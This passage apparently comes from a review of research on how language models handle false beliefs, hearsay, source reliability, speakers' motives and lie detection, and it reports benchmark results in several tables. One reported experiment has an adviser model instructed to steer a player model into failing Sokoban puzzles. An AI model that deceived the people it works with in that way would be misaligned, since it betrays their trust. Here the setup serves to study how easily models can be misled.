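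Models were much better at confirming a false belief when it belonged to James or Mary than when it belonged to the speaker. Newer models confirmed 95% of these third-person beliefs and 62.6% of false first-person ones, while older models confirmed 79% and 52.5%. According to Nature Asia's 2025 press release of the same title, "newer" means released in or after May 2024, when GPT-4o came out, so even the newer models are old by now.

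The third-person results are more relevant to fiction, because the narrator is not usually the person asking the question. But none of KaBLE's templates covers the mixed case where someone pastes a first-person story into a chatbot, so that the story contains "I believe" and the question is about "the narrator".

A high mark is also limited evidence of understanding, because the correct answer to every question about who believes what is yes, and a program that always answered yes would get full marks. A low mark is more informative, because something must have led the model away from an answer it could have copied from the prompt.

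The same problem affects a finding about the word "know". Suzgun and colleagues report that models verified statements more accurately after cues such as "I know" (92.1%) than without them (85.7%), and suggest that the models rely too much on surface wording. But the "I know" task has a fixed answer only when the statement is true, and that answer is again yes, so the cue may just make models more likely to agree.

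### Did the models misunderstand, or answer a different question?

James Zou, who led the study with Mirac Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). He tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The model explains that the 10% figure is a myth and doesn't acknowledge his belief.

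One could object that this model understood him. It may have recognized that his belief was false and judged that correcting it was more useful than repeating it. On this view, KaBLE shows that models answer the wrong question, not that they can't represent a false belief. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a management scholar who commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's 2025 round-up of expert reactions, also says the models confuse attributing a belief with verifying a fact. He still counts this as a failure, because a doctor or a court may need to know what someone believes before anyone corrects it.

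Nguyen and Salim tested the objection in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026). They gave ten open-weight models KaBLE's first-person task, then repeated it with a reminder that the job was to answer the question about the user's stated belief, not to fact-check. The table shows how often each model confirmed a false belief introduced by "I believe".

| Model | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
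|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 91% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 28% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 33% | 96% |

A one-sentence instruction not to check the facts removed most of the errors, which supports the objection. An instruction to check the facts first increased the errors. Across four wordings ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain"), average accuracy on false beliefs was 48.3% with no added instruction, 37.2% when the models were told to check the facts and 80.7% when they were told not to.

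The models' written reasoning also supports this. For example, when Gemma 3 12B received a garbled claim about the First Crusade that the user "supposed" to be true, it began by misreading the question: "The question asks if the statement within it is true". Nguyen and Salim had another model classify 9,000 such pieces of reasoning. On false claims, models answered correctly 25.1% of the time when they had checked the facts and 75.8% of the time when they hadn't.

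Wording made a large difference too. Nguyen and Salim tried 18 ways of expressing a belief and measured how much more often models confirmed that the speaker held it when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap was 28 points for "I believe", 49 for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". For "I seriously doubt" it was −14 points, so models confirmed the speaker's doubt less often when the claim was true. This reversal would make sense if the models were fact-checking the speaker, because someone who doubts a true claim is mistaken.

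The five largest models did well on claims stated with "I am 80% confident" but lost between 18 and 48 points on false claims stated with "100% confident". If this carries over to fiction, models will be worst at reporting a narrator's mistaken belief when the narrator sounds most certain of it.

The right answer is always "yes", so the reminder might have worked partly by making models more agreeable. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions among the options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for the word "yes". They did not try questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which a model that always agreed would get wrong.

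Another of their experiments does control for agreeableness. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier words when they produce the next one. Nguyen and Salim weakened the models' attention to the claim while they answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%. When they asked the same model whether those claims were true, so that the right answer was no, its accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%. A model that had merely become more agreeable would have done much worse on the second task. But of the ten models, the intervention clearly helped only this one.

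For most of these models, then, the objection looks right. They can report a false belief, but a habit of checking facts interferes. Three of the four Qwen 3.5 models, released in 2026, did far worse without the reminder than the older Llama 3.3 70B, so the habit has not simply faded with newer releases. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed frontier models, and the models named on KaBLE's public leaderboard are from 2024 and early 2025, so neither source shows how the strongest systems of late 2026 would do.

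### When "someone said" it

A narrator also repeats what other people have told him, and a careful reader gives this less weight than what the story has established. *Hearsay or Fact?* measured whether models do the same. Each item has a short description of a scene and a statement about it. The model estimates the probability that the statement is true. In a separate conversation, it estimates this again with one extra sentence that makes the statement more or less likely. That sentence comes after either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

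The main measure is how far the extra sentence moves the model's estimate in the right direction. If a model starts at 40%, rises to 60% after a supporting sentence and falls to 10% after an opposing one, it has moved 20 and 30 points in the right directions, so its score is the average, 25. A move in the wrong direction counts as negative.

The experiment covered 15 configurations, each combining a model with its settings and the software used to access it. When the sentence was presented as something learned, all 15 moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 points. Presenting it as a report instead reduced the movement in 13 of them, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The exceptions were OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, whose 0.9-point reduction was too small to distinguish from chance, and Qwen 3.5 4B, which moved slightly more after a report.

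The paper compares how often estimates moved the wrong way under the two wordings for seven configurations:

| Model | Movement when learned (points) | Reduction when reported (points) | Wrong-way moves, learned | Wrong-way moves, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0% | 7.9% |
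| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 14.6% | 17.3% |

The smaller movements are what one would expect from a model that discounts hearsay, but the extra wrong-way moves are not. Discounting means going only part of the way towards the new estimate. If a model starts at p₀ and would go to p₁ on learning something for certain, then after a report it should go to

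p₀ + w(p₁ − p₀)

where w is its trust in the report, between 0 and 1. Suppose it starts at 80% and would drop to 20%. With w = 0.5 it drops to 50%, and with w = 0 it ignores the report and stays at 80%. No value of w in that range takes it above 80%. To end up there, the model has to treat the report as evidence against what it says.

Some models did this. In one item about two college football players, the added claim was that the players were all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B's estimate started at 80%, fell to 0% when the model "learned" this, and rose to 100% when "someone said" it. Disbelieving such a report is sensible, but that alone would have left the estimate at 80%.

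*Hearsay or Fact?* offers two explanations. People who add "someone said" when they don't need to often imply doubt, so models may have learned to treat the phrase as a hint that the claim is false. Or the model may reason about the conversation instead of the claim, for instance about why someone would say such a thing. For example, a speaker who calls two football players ten-year-olds may well be mocking grown men.

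Random variation could explain some of the other reversals. Each model gives its two estimates in separate conversations, and answers to an identical prompt differed by 9.6 points on average for Qwen3 8B and 7.7 for OLMo 2. If discounting shrinks a movement from ten points to three, variation that large will reverse its direction more often. This explanation is less plausible for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose repeated answers differed by only 2.3 points, but its wrong-way moves also increased only slightly, from about 22 to 28 of 240 updates. The paper neither tested discounting as a mechanism nor ruled it out.

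Further evidence suggests that models don't discount reported sentences uniformly. OLMo 2's response to supporting sentences fell from 14.4 points to 4.7 when those sentences were reported, while its response to opposing sentences stayed at almost 26 points. GPT-6.1 Sol showed nearly the reverse pattern, with most of the reduction in its response to opposing sentences.

The experiment can't show whether the models discounted hearsay by the right amount, because no people did the same task. An anonymous remark about something ordinary may deserve almost full belief, and "something else you learned" practically guarantees that the sentence is true. The experiment also used only one reporting phrase and never named the speaker, so it didn't test how models treat sources of differing reliability.

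### Asserting what one doesn't believe

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". By saying that it is raining, the speaker presents herself as believing it, and then she denies that she does. The sentence doesn't contradict itself, since it can rain without her believing it. To see why it is odd, a listener has to think about the speaker's state of mind as well as the weather.

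Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested how models handle sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". They ran Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and K2-Horizon families, each with and without written reasoning. The models first acted as listeners. They read that someone called Robin had sincerely said such a sentence, and judged whether this made sense. For comparison, Robin also said ordinary sentences ("..., but that's okay") and plain contradictions ("..., but it isn't").

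Nearly all the models ranked Moore's sentences between the other two kinds, as people do. Rephrasing the sentences made little difference, but changing the context made a large one. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin isn't vouching for the worksheet, so it isn't odd for her to disagree with it. This context raised acceptance of Moore's sentences by 53 points with reasoning and 40 without. It had much less effect on ordinary sentences and on a Moorean sentence that wasn't printed on the worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that").

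So the models distinguished between asserting a sentence and reading it out. To test whether they did so by reasoning about Robin, Zheng and colleagues described twelve situations that differed in the facts, her evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. As speakers, the models rated how likely she was in each situation to say that p was true, that it was false, that she didn't know, or that it was true but she didn't believe it. As listeners, they were given one of these statements and rated how likely each situation was.

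The two sets of ratings should be related. In the theory that Zheng and colleagues used, a listener works backwards from what a speaker would say:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

If Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, the second factor is zero, and a listener who hears the sentence should rule that situation out.

The models' answers as speakers often conflicted with their answers as listeners. For example, Robin might have good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but be so frightened that she believes it isn't. In situations like this, most of the models, as speakers, expected her to say that it was unsafe and ruled out "It's safe, but I don't believe it". Yet many of the same models, as listeners, took that sentence as a sign that she was in such a situation. With reasoning on, listeners accepted 27% to 58% of the situations that speakers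 had ruled out, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they accepted 2% to 34%. Only four of the 24 runs showed no mismatch.

The models' answer as listeners in the skywalk case is defensible. Some philosophers hold that a person can reasonably say Moore's sentence in this situation, when her evidence and feelings conflict. The problem is that the models' answers as listeners don't follow from their answers as speakers.

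The scoring may also exaggerate the mismatch. Zheng and colleagues treated a sentence as ruled out when its probability fell below a threshold of 4% to 15%, depending on the model. But if Robin would say a strange sentence 3% of the time on the skywalk and never anywhere else, a listener who hears it should be certain that she is on the skywalk. The scoring would still treat the sentence as ruled out there, so a consistent model could appear to contradict itself.

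The written reasoning suggests what the models did instead. Zheng and colleagues had another model label the steps in 1,741 pieces of reasoning. In 70% of the cases without context, the models cited a rule, such as Moore's paradox or the principle that asserting something implies believing it, and then rejected the sentence. When the context made the sentence acceptable, the models mostly reinterpreted it, for example by treating the first half as a quotation. None reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could say. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, but here it fits the mismatch between speakers and listeners.

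Recalling a rule works for a famous puzzle that philosophers have discussed since the 1940s. It would help less with a narrator, who seldom announces that he doesn't believe his own words. He might say that he locked the door, then prop a chair against it a page later. The reader has to work out what he believes from both the statement and the action, and may conclude that he is lying. Robin wasn't lying in any of the twelve situations, so the study doesn't show whether models can draw that conclusion.

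## How models weigh a speaker's track record and motives

Readers usually know something about a speaker, such as a track record or a motive, that helps them judge a claim. A man who says he locked the door at nine may have been wrong about times before, or he may stand to inherit from the woman he shut out. A poor record makes him less reliable but doesn't show whether he is lying or mistaken, while a motive gives a specific reason to doubt his sincerity. Researchers have tested whether models use track records and motives, but mostly with news sites, forecasts and sales pitches rather than stories.

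### Learn2Discern

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) varied the reliability of a source independently of the truth of its claims. Their benchmark, Learn2Discern, pairs 4,248 questions that have numerical answers with 132 news websites.

In each trial, the model first answers a question, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. It then reads a message of the form "S said the answer is C. What do you think now?", where S is one of the websites, and gives a new answer. The claim C is the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3, and any site, from a respected newspaper to a fringe site, can make any of these claims. The sites' reliability scores combine several published rating schemes, which mostly agree with one another.

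Ashkinaze and colleagues measure two things. Source discernment is the rank correlation between how far the model moves from its first answer and how reliable the site is. A rank correlation compares two orderings, and runs from 1 when they match exactly, through 0 when they are unrelated, to −1 when they are opposite. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between how far the model moves and how much the claim would improve its answer. If P₁ is the model's first answer and T is the truth, the improvement is

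I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

Suppose the true answer is 60 and the model first says 45, so that it is out by 15.

| Claim | Claim's error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 15 − 0 = 15 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 − 30 = −15 |
| 120 | 60 | 15 − 60 = −45 |

A model with good truth discernment would adjust its estimate most for the claim of 60 and least for the claim of 120. It isn't told the correct answer, so it has to judge how plausible each claim is from what it already knows.

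Ashkinaze and colleagues ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models. The table covers eight of them, and its last column shows how often each model kept a correct first answer when a site contradicted it.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |
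| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.03 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model, so the models nearly ignored reliability. How far they moved followed a site's popularity about twice as closely as its reliability (0.07 compared with 0.03 overall), although both effects were small. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

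The correlation alone could understate how much the models respond to reliability, because some questions have much larger answers than others, which affects how far a model shifts its answer regardless of the site. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing pairs of trials with the same question and claim but different sites. The models shifted further for the more reliable site in only 51% or 52% of pairs, counting ties as half. Ties pull this figure towards 50%, and they must have been common, since the models didn't shift at all in nearly half of all trials. Even so, a model that gave much weight to reliability would have scored higher.

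Truth discernment is harder to interpret. In the example above, a model that trusted every claim equally and always went halfway towards it would move by 7.5 for the claims of 60 and 30, and by 37.5 for the claim of 120. It would move furthest for the worst claim because that claim was furthest from its first answer, and its score would be strongly negative. A score near zero can therefore reflect some resistance to wild claims, at least when the model's first answers are fairly good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of −0.25 probably means that it went along with most claims, not that it preferred false ones. This would fit with the fact that it gave up almost half of its correct answers.

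Newer models were better at discerning truth but not at discerning sources. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22, while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. Within a model family, larger models also tended to have better truth discernment, except in Qwen2.5. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a model can use general reasoning to judge whether a claim is plausible, but needs to know about a particular website to judge it, and training may not supply that knowledge. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so these scores don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

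The models also made better use of outside claims on the question sets where their first answers were more accurate (a correlation of 0.58 across 65 combinations of model and question set). But a source's reliability matters most to someone who can't judge the claim independently, such as a reader who has just met an invented character and has no prior knowledge of what that character did.

### Misjudging sources and ignoring one's own judgement

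The wording "S said the answer is C" sounds like hearsay from the user, which a model might reasonably discount whatever the source. To test whether this explained the results, Ashkinaze and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that they had searched the web and verified that the site gave this answer, or showed them the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed below 0.04 in every case.

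Such low scores could mean that a model doesn't know which sites are reliable, or that it knows but doesn't act on it. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving their new answer, and told them to move their answer further for more reliable sites. The models' ratings correlated only moderately with the published ones (0.41), so they did misjudge many sites. How far they moved their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, compared with 0.09 for the published ones, so they followed their own ratings much more consistently, but still far from perfectly.

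The correlation of 0.46 may exaggerate the inconsistency, because even a model that applied its ratings exactly would get a correlation below 1. If a model goes a fifth of the way towards a claim 100 units away, it moves by 20. If it goes all the way to a claim 10 units away, it moves by only 10, though it has trusted that source much more.

Other instructions had mixed effects. Asking a model to consider whether its first answer was correct helped it keep correct answers, and asking for step-by-step reasoning improved its handling of true and false claims. Telling models to treat the task as Bayesian updating, which means weighing new evidence by its strength, made them more sensitive to sources but also made them revise too much in general, so they abandoned more correct answers.

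### Sources described as unreliable

A model can't be expected to know the record of every small news site. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, avoided this problem by stating the source's accuracy in the prompt. They gave small open-weight models multiple-choice questions with four options and a hint that one option was right. They asked each question hundreds of times with and without the hint to measure how much it changed the model's chance of choosing that option.

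In the main test of declared accuracy, the prompt describes a predictor that is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It then reports that the predictor chose, say, option D. Bayes' rule gives the correct response. If D is the right answer, the predictor names it with probability r. If another option is right, the predictor names D with probability (1 − r)/3. Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which the odds on D should change:

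new odds = old odds × 3r / (1 − r)

At r = 25% the factor is 1, because the predictor is only guessing. Below 25% its choice counts as evidence against D, and at r = 0 it rules D out. The table compares this rule with how often two models chose the option the predictor named.

| Declared accuracy | Bayes' rule, starting from 50% | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 50% | 49% | 49% |
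| 0% | 0% | 79% | 73% |
| 5% | 14% | 84% | 71% |
| 25% | 50% | 85% | 72% |
| 50% | 75% | 87% | 72% |
| 95% | 98% | 94% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 96% | 78% |

Both models shifted strongly towards a predictor's choice even when the prompt said the predictor was never right. Raising the stated accuracy increased this effect only a little, especially in Gemma. Most of the effect came simply from the prompt putting an option forward.

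The models gave an option a lower probability when someone in the prompt explicitly rejected it. When a professor thought the answer was *not* D, the average shift in log-odds was enough to lower D from 50% to about 4% in Qwen and 18% in Gemma. But the models did not infer that an option must be wrong if someone who is always wrong endorses it.

Guo and colleagues also varied who gave the hint. On the same scale, a hint that "my dog" favoured an option would have raised that option from 50% to about 92% in Qwen and 89% in Gemma, compared with 98% and 97% for a professor. The effect also depended on the question. When the dog's hint swayed a model on a question, a friend's hint usually did too, and the two effects had correlations of 0.86 in Qwen and 0.89 in Gemma.

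When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average effect shrank to the equivalent of a rise from 50% to 61%. The effect should arguably have been negative, but the prompt's wording makes this unclear, because the models were told that the malicious actor *thinks* the answer is D, not that he says so. A liar's private beliefs may be accurate, and anyone who learned them would have good reason to move towards them. A fairer test of whether models distrust liars would report what the malicious actor said.

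The predictor test has no such ambiguity, but it covers only two models with about two billion parameters each. Guo and colleagues chose small models because they needed many repeated answers, and they leave open whether larger ones behave the same way. To show how the habit could arise, they trained a tiny model on invented questions with hints from two sources, one informative and one not, and rewarded it equally for following either. It learned to follow both, though it followed the informative one more. Chat training could have a similar effect if it rewards agreement with users' suggestions, but Guo and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the training of the models they tested.

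### How far a good record extends

The models in Learn2Discern can also be defended on the grounds that a site that prints political falsehoods may still copy a World Bank figure correctly, so its low rating may be a poor reason to doubt that figure. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a source's credibility can depend on the claim. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested this by giving two invented speakers a record on one subject and having them make claims about other subjects.

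The speakers, Oren and Teo, live in a fictional village on a river. Each week they forecast the river's level, and the prompt lists twenty weeks of forecasts beside what happened. One of them was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10, which is no better than tossing a coin. The model then reads an explanation of an event in the village and rates from 0 to 100 how likely it is to be true. For example, the explanation might be that a summer fever came from the goat pens on the east bank, or that it came from the spirits of the burial ground. In separate prompts, the better forecaster, the worse one, or nobody endorses the explanation.

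Because the claim stays the same, any difference between the ratings must come from who endorses it. The table shows how many more points a model gave a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
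| DeepSeek V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six models trusted the better forecaster more about the river, so they can use a track record when the prompt lists the hits and misses in full. This makes the near-zero scores in Learn2Discern look less like a general inability to weigh sources, because the models there had to recall information about a website and apply it without a reminder. Guo and colleagues also stated their predictor's accuracy, but they gave it as a percentage and used much smaller models. Either difference might explain why their results were so much worse.

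Five of the models also applied the speaker's track record to claims about natural causes, while Llama applied it almost entirely to forecasts. It isn't obvious which approach is right, since skill at predicting a river is at best weak evidence of knowing what causes a fever. The prompts never reveal the true causes, so the experiment measures how far models extend trust but not whether they are right to do so.

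None of the models gave the better forecaster much extra credit about spirits. They might have treated a forecasting record as irrelevant to spirits, or rated the spiritual claims as too implausible for anyone's endorsement to help. Without an endorsement, those claims received ratings of 7 or less. Guan therefore told the models that they were lifelong residents of a village where spirits exist, which raised these ratings to between 26 and 63. In Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, the better forecaster still added only 5 to 9 points to spiritual claims, compared with 25 to 27 for natural ones. DeepSeek showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Qwen now gave the better forecaster about as much extra credit for spiritual claims as for natural ones, which suggests that implausibility had been the obstacle for Qwen.

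Guan also varied how the better forecaster explained his success. The forecaster said either that he read the water level from a marked post or that a river spirit told him. His twenty-week record was the same in both versions, but all six models gave him less extra credit on claims about natural causes when he mentioned the spirit. For GPT-5, that extra credit fell from 11.5 points to −4.7, so his endorsement counted for slightly less than that of a man who had only guessed. Mentioning the spirit gained him almost nothing on spiritual claims.

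This reaction can be defended. Someone can report events accurately and still explain them badly, as Huck Finn does, and a forecaster who credits a spirit has given some evidence that his explanations are poor. In the version where spirits are real, however, his account is evidence that he has access to them. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly treated it that way. It gave him 14.4 points of extra credit on spiritual claims when he said a spirit guided him, but only 3.0 when he said he used the post. Readers of a ghost story have to make the same kind of adjustment, because a narrator's competence depends on what exists in the story's world.

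This result is harder to interpret because the instruction changed both the model's role and the facts of the world. Sonnet may have been acting as a villager who believes in spirits instead of reasoning about what a reliable witness would know.

In another part of the study, Guan attributed grand but meaningless statements about the cosmos to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. In an earlier survey across 24 countries, people had found such statements more credible from a scientist, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. Six models each rated the statements twice, once as themselves and once in the role of a survey participant. The spiritual leader instead scored higher in ten of these twelve cases, and the other two were practically ties. When Guan rewrote the statements to be equally meaningless but use words such as "entropy" and "decoherence", the physicist scored higher in ten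 of the twelve cases. The models seem to have given more credit to the speaker whose role matched the vocabulary. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so the pattern may not hold generally, but a lying narrator who uses the vocabulary of his supposed profession could benefit from it.

### Motives

Oren and Teo have no reason to mislead anyone. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied speakers who do have a reason to. They use the term "motivational vigilance" for the skill of considering a speaker's intentions and incentives before believing what the speaker says.

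One experiment compared advice with answers seen in secret. Two players see different pictures of blue and yellow dots and estimate the difference between the numbers of each colour, which is the same in both pictures. The second player then either receives a number as advice from the first or secretly sees the first player's real answer. A rival can give misleading advice, but has no chance to mislead with an answer he doesn't know anyone will see. As the second player, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shifted their estimates further towards the secretly seen answer than towards the advice, as people do. The models also shifted their estimates further when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it.

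To test for finer judgements, Wu and colleagues used a mathematical model of how a rational listener treats a recommendation. It assumes that the speaker cares partly about the listener's outcome, R_L, and partly about his own, R_S:

joint reward = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

Here λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. The speaker is more likely to make a recommendation when its joint reward is higher. The listener works backwards from this to estimate how good the product is.

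Suppose a product is equally likely to be good (+1 for the buyer) or bad (−1), and the speaker earns a commission worth 2 if the product sells. For a friend with λ = 0.9, recommending a good product has a joint reward of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, and recommending a bad one has −0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7. If staying silent is worth 0 and the friend chooses the better option fairly consistently, she recommends a good product about 90% of the time and a bad one about 20% of the time. Her recommendation should raise the listener's estimate that the product is good from 50% to 82%. For a stranger with λ = 0.1, the joint rewards are 1.9 and 1.7. He recommends nearly everything, so the estimate stays at about 50%.

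Wu and colleagues gave language models short scenarios about finance, property and medicine in which four speakers, who differed in how close they were to the listener, each recommended something in return for one of four possible payments. In separate conversations, the models rated how trustworthy each speaker was, how attractive each payment was and how good the recommended option seemed. Wu and colleagues then used the trust and payment ratings to calculate how a rational listener would rate the option, and correlated the result with the models' own ratings of it. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

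| Model | Correlation with the rational listener |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.876 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 |
| o1 | 0.705 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.326 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.288 |

The best models came close to the rational listener. Models trained to reason at length (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1) did worse. DeepSeek R1's correlation was 0.793 when it received the recommendation itself and −0.141 when it was helping a user who had received one. The results for the reasoning models are less certain because Wu and colleagues ran them only 10 times per condition, compared with at least 40 for most of the others. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

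These correlations measure whether a model's opinions of the products are consistent with its trust in the speakers. A model that trusted strangers more than friends could score just as well if its opinions reflected that trust. The calculation also assumes that the speaker knows how good the product is, so it cannot represent an adviser who is honest but ignorant. Wu and colleagues leave combining motives and competence to later work, though a reader needs to consider both to tell a lying narrator from a mistaken one.

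The models' agreement with the rational listener almost disappeared with real advertising. Wu and colleagues removed the brand names from transcripts of 300 randomly chosen YouTube sponsorship segments. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B how good the product was, how much the channel gained from the deal and how much the channel could be trusted to care about its viewers. Across twelve combinations of model and prompt, the correlations between the models' answers and the rational listener's ranged from −0.011 to 0.190.

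They then told the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The correlations rose to between 0.029 and 0.312, and the increase was statistically significant in eight of the twelve combinations. GPT-4o made the largest gain, from −0.006 to 0.312, when it answered directly on behalf of a user. Even with this instruction, the models did better on short advertisements than on long ones. In one setting, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.386 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and −0.001 for the longest quarter. Wu and colleagues infer that the extra material distracts models from the speaker's motives. If so, this would be a serious problem with a text as long as a novel.

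Some of the drop probably has other causes. In the scenarios, a model rated all sixteen combinations of speaker and payment within one conversation, so the differences between them were easy to see. It judged each YouTube segment in a separate conversation, with nothing to compare it to. Every YouTuber was also a paid promoter, and if their incentives and trustworthiness varied less than those of a friend and a stranger, the correlations would be lower even for a model that took both into account. A transcript may also describe what the product does, which is a legitimate reason to think well of it. But the added instruction did help, which suggests that the drop came at least partly from models failing to consider motives.

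### Skill at a task and resistance to bad advice

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) found that models can get better at working out the truth for themselves without becoming harder to mislead. The study used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

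One language model played puzzles while another advised it. The adviser had the correct solution from a planning program and was instructed either to help the player or to make it fail. It could mislead the player by steering it into a dead end or by wasting the player's limited moves. The player was told only that the advice might or might not be useful, except in a third condition, which warned it that the adviser might be trying to deceive it. Five models each took both roles, and every pairing played ten puzzles.

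Robinson and colleagues measured vigilance on a scale from −1 to 1. A player gains a point for solving a puzzle despite bad advice, or for using good advice to solve one it had failed alone. It loses a point when bad advice makes it fail a puzzle it could have solved, or when it fails despite good advice. The score leaves out games in which the player would have done what the adviser wanted anyway, because these can't show whether the advice had an effect.

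| Model | Puzzles solved alone | Vigilance | Vigilance when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.07 | −0.06 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast were almost equally good at the puzzles. With a malicious adviser, GPT-5 still solved 44 out of 50, while Grok solved only about a quarter. Grok had access to the whole board and could check whether a suggested move would trap a box, but it often followed the suggestion anyway. Five models are too few to establish how skill and vigilance are related in general, but Grok's results show that a model can have skill without vigilance.

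The warning helped Gemini 2.5 Pro most. After being warned, Gemini solved nearly as many puzzles with malicious advice as it did alone. Grok improved but still did far worse than without an adviser, and the warning made almost no difference to DeepSeek R1. As in the YouTube experiment, some models took a speaker's motives into account only after a reminder.

Players generally wrote more reasoning when they solved a puzzle despite a malicious adviser than when they played alone, and less when they failed a puzzle they could have solved. In the failed cases, they may have accepted the adviser's plan instead of making their own, but it's unclear from the figures whether they failed because they reasoned less.

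GPT-5's high score doesn't show that it recognised when an adviser was malicious, because it could have rejected each bad move just by looking at the board. It also solved every puzzle on its own, so it never had a chance to show that it could benefit from good advice, and a player that ignored all advisers would have scored even higher. GPT-5 did write less when the advice was good, which suggests that it took the advice into account.

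## Detecting lies in real people's accounts and conversations

Someone reading a witness statement or a hotel review often has only the text, unlike a player in a puzzle game, who can check an adviser's suggestion against the board. Psychologists and computer scientists have long tried to detect lies from words alone, and their results give some idea of how much a text reveals about its author's sincerity.

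### What the words can reveal

Suppose one man tells a detective, "I locked the door at nine and went to bed." Another says, "I was locking up when next door's taxi came, and the key stuck, so I had to fetch some oil." Under most text-based theories of lying, the second account would be more credible. It has more of the sights, times and places that people tend to remember from events they experienced. It includes a complication, the stuck key, which a liar might not think to invent. It also includes a detail the detective could check by asking the taxi firm. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, explain that this last cue only requires that a detail could be checked, so software can use it without outside evidence.

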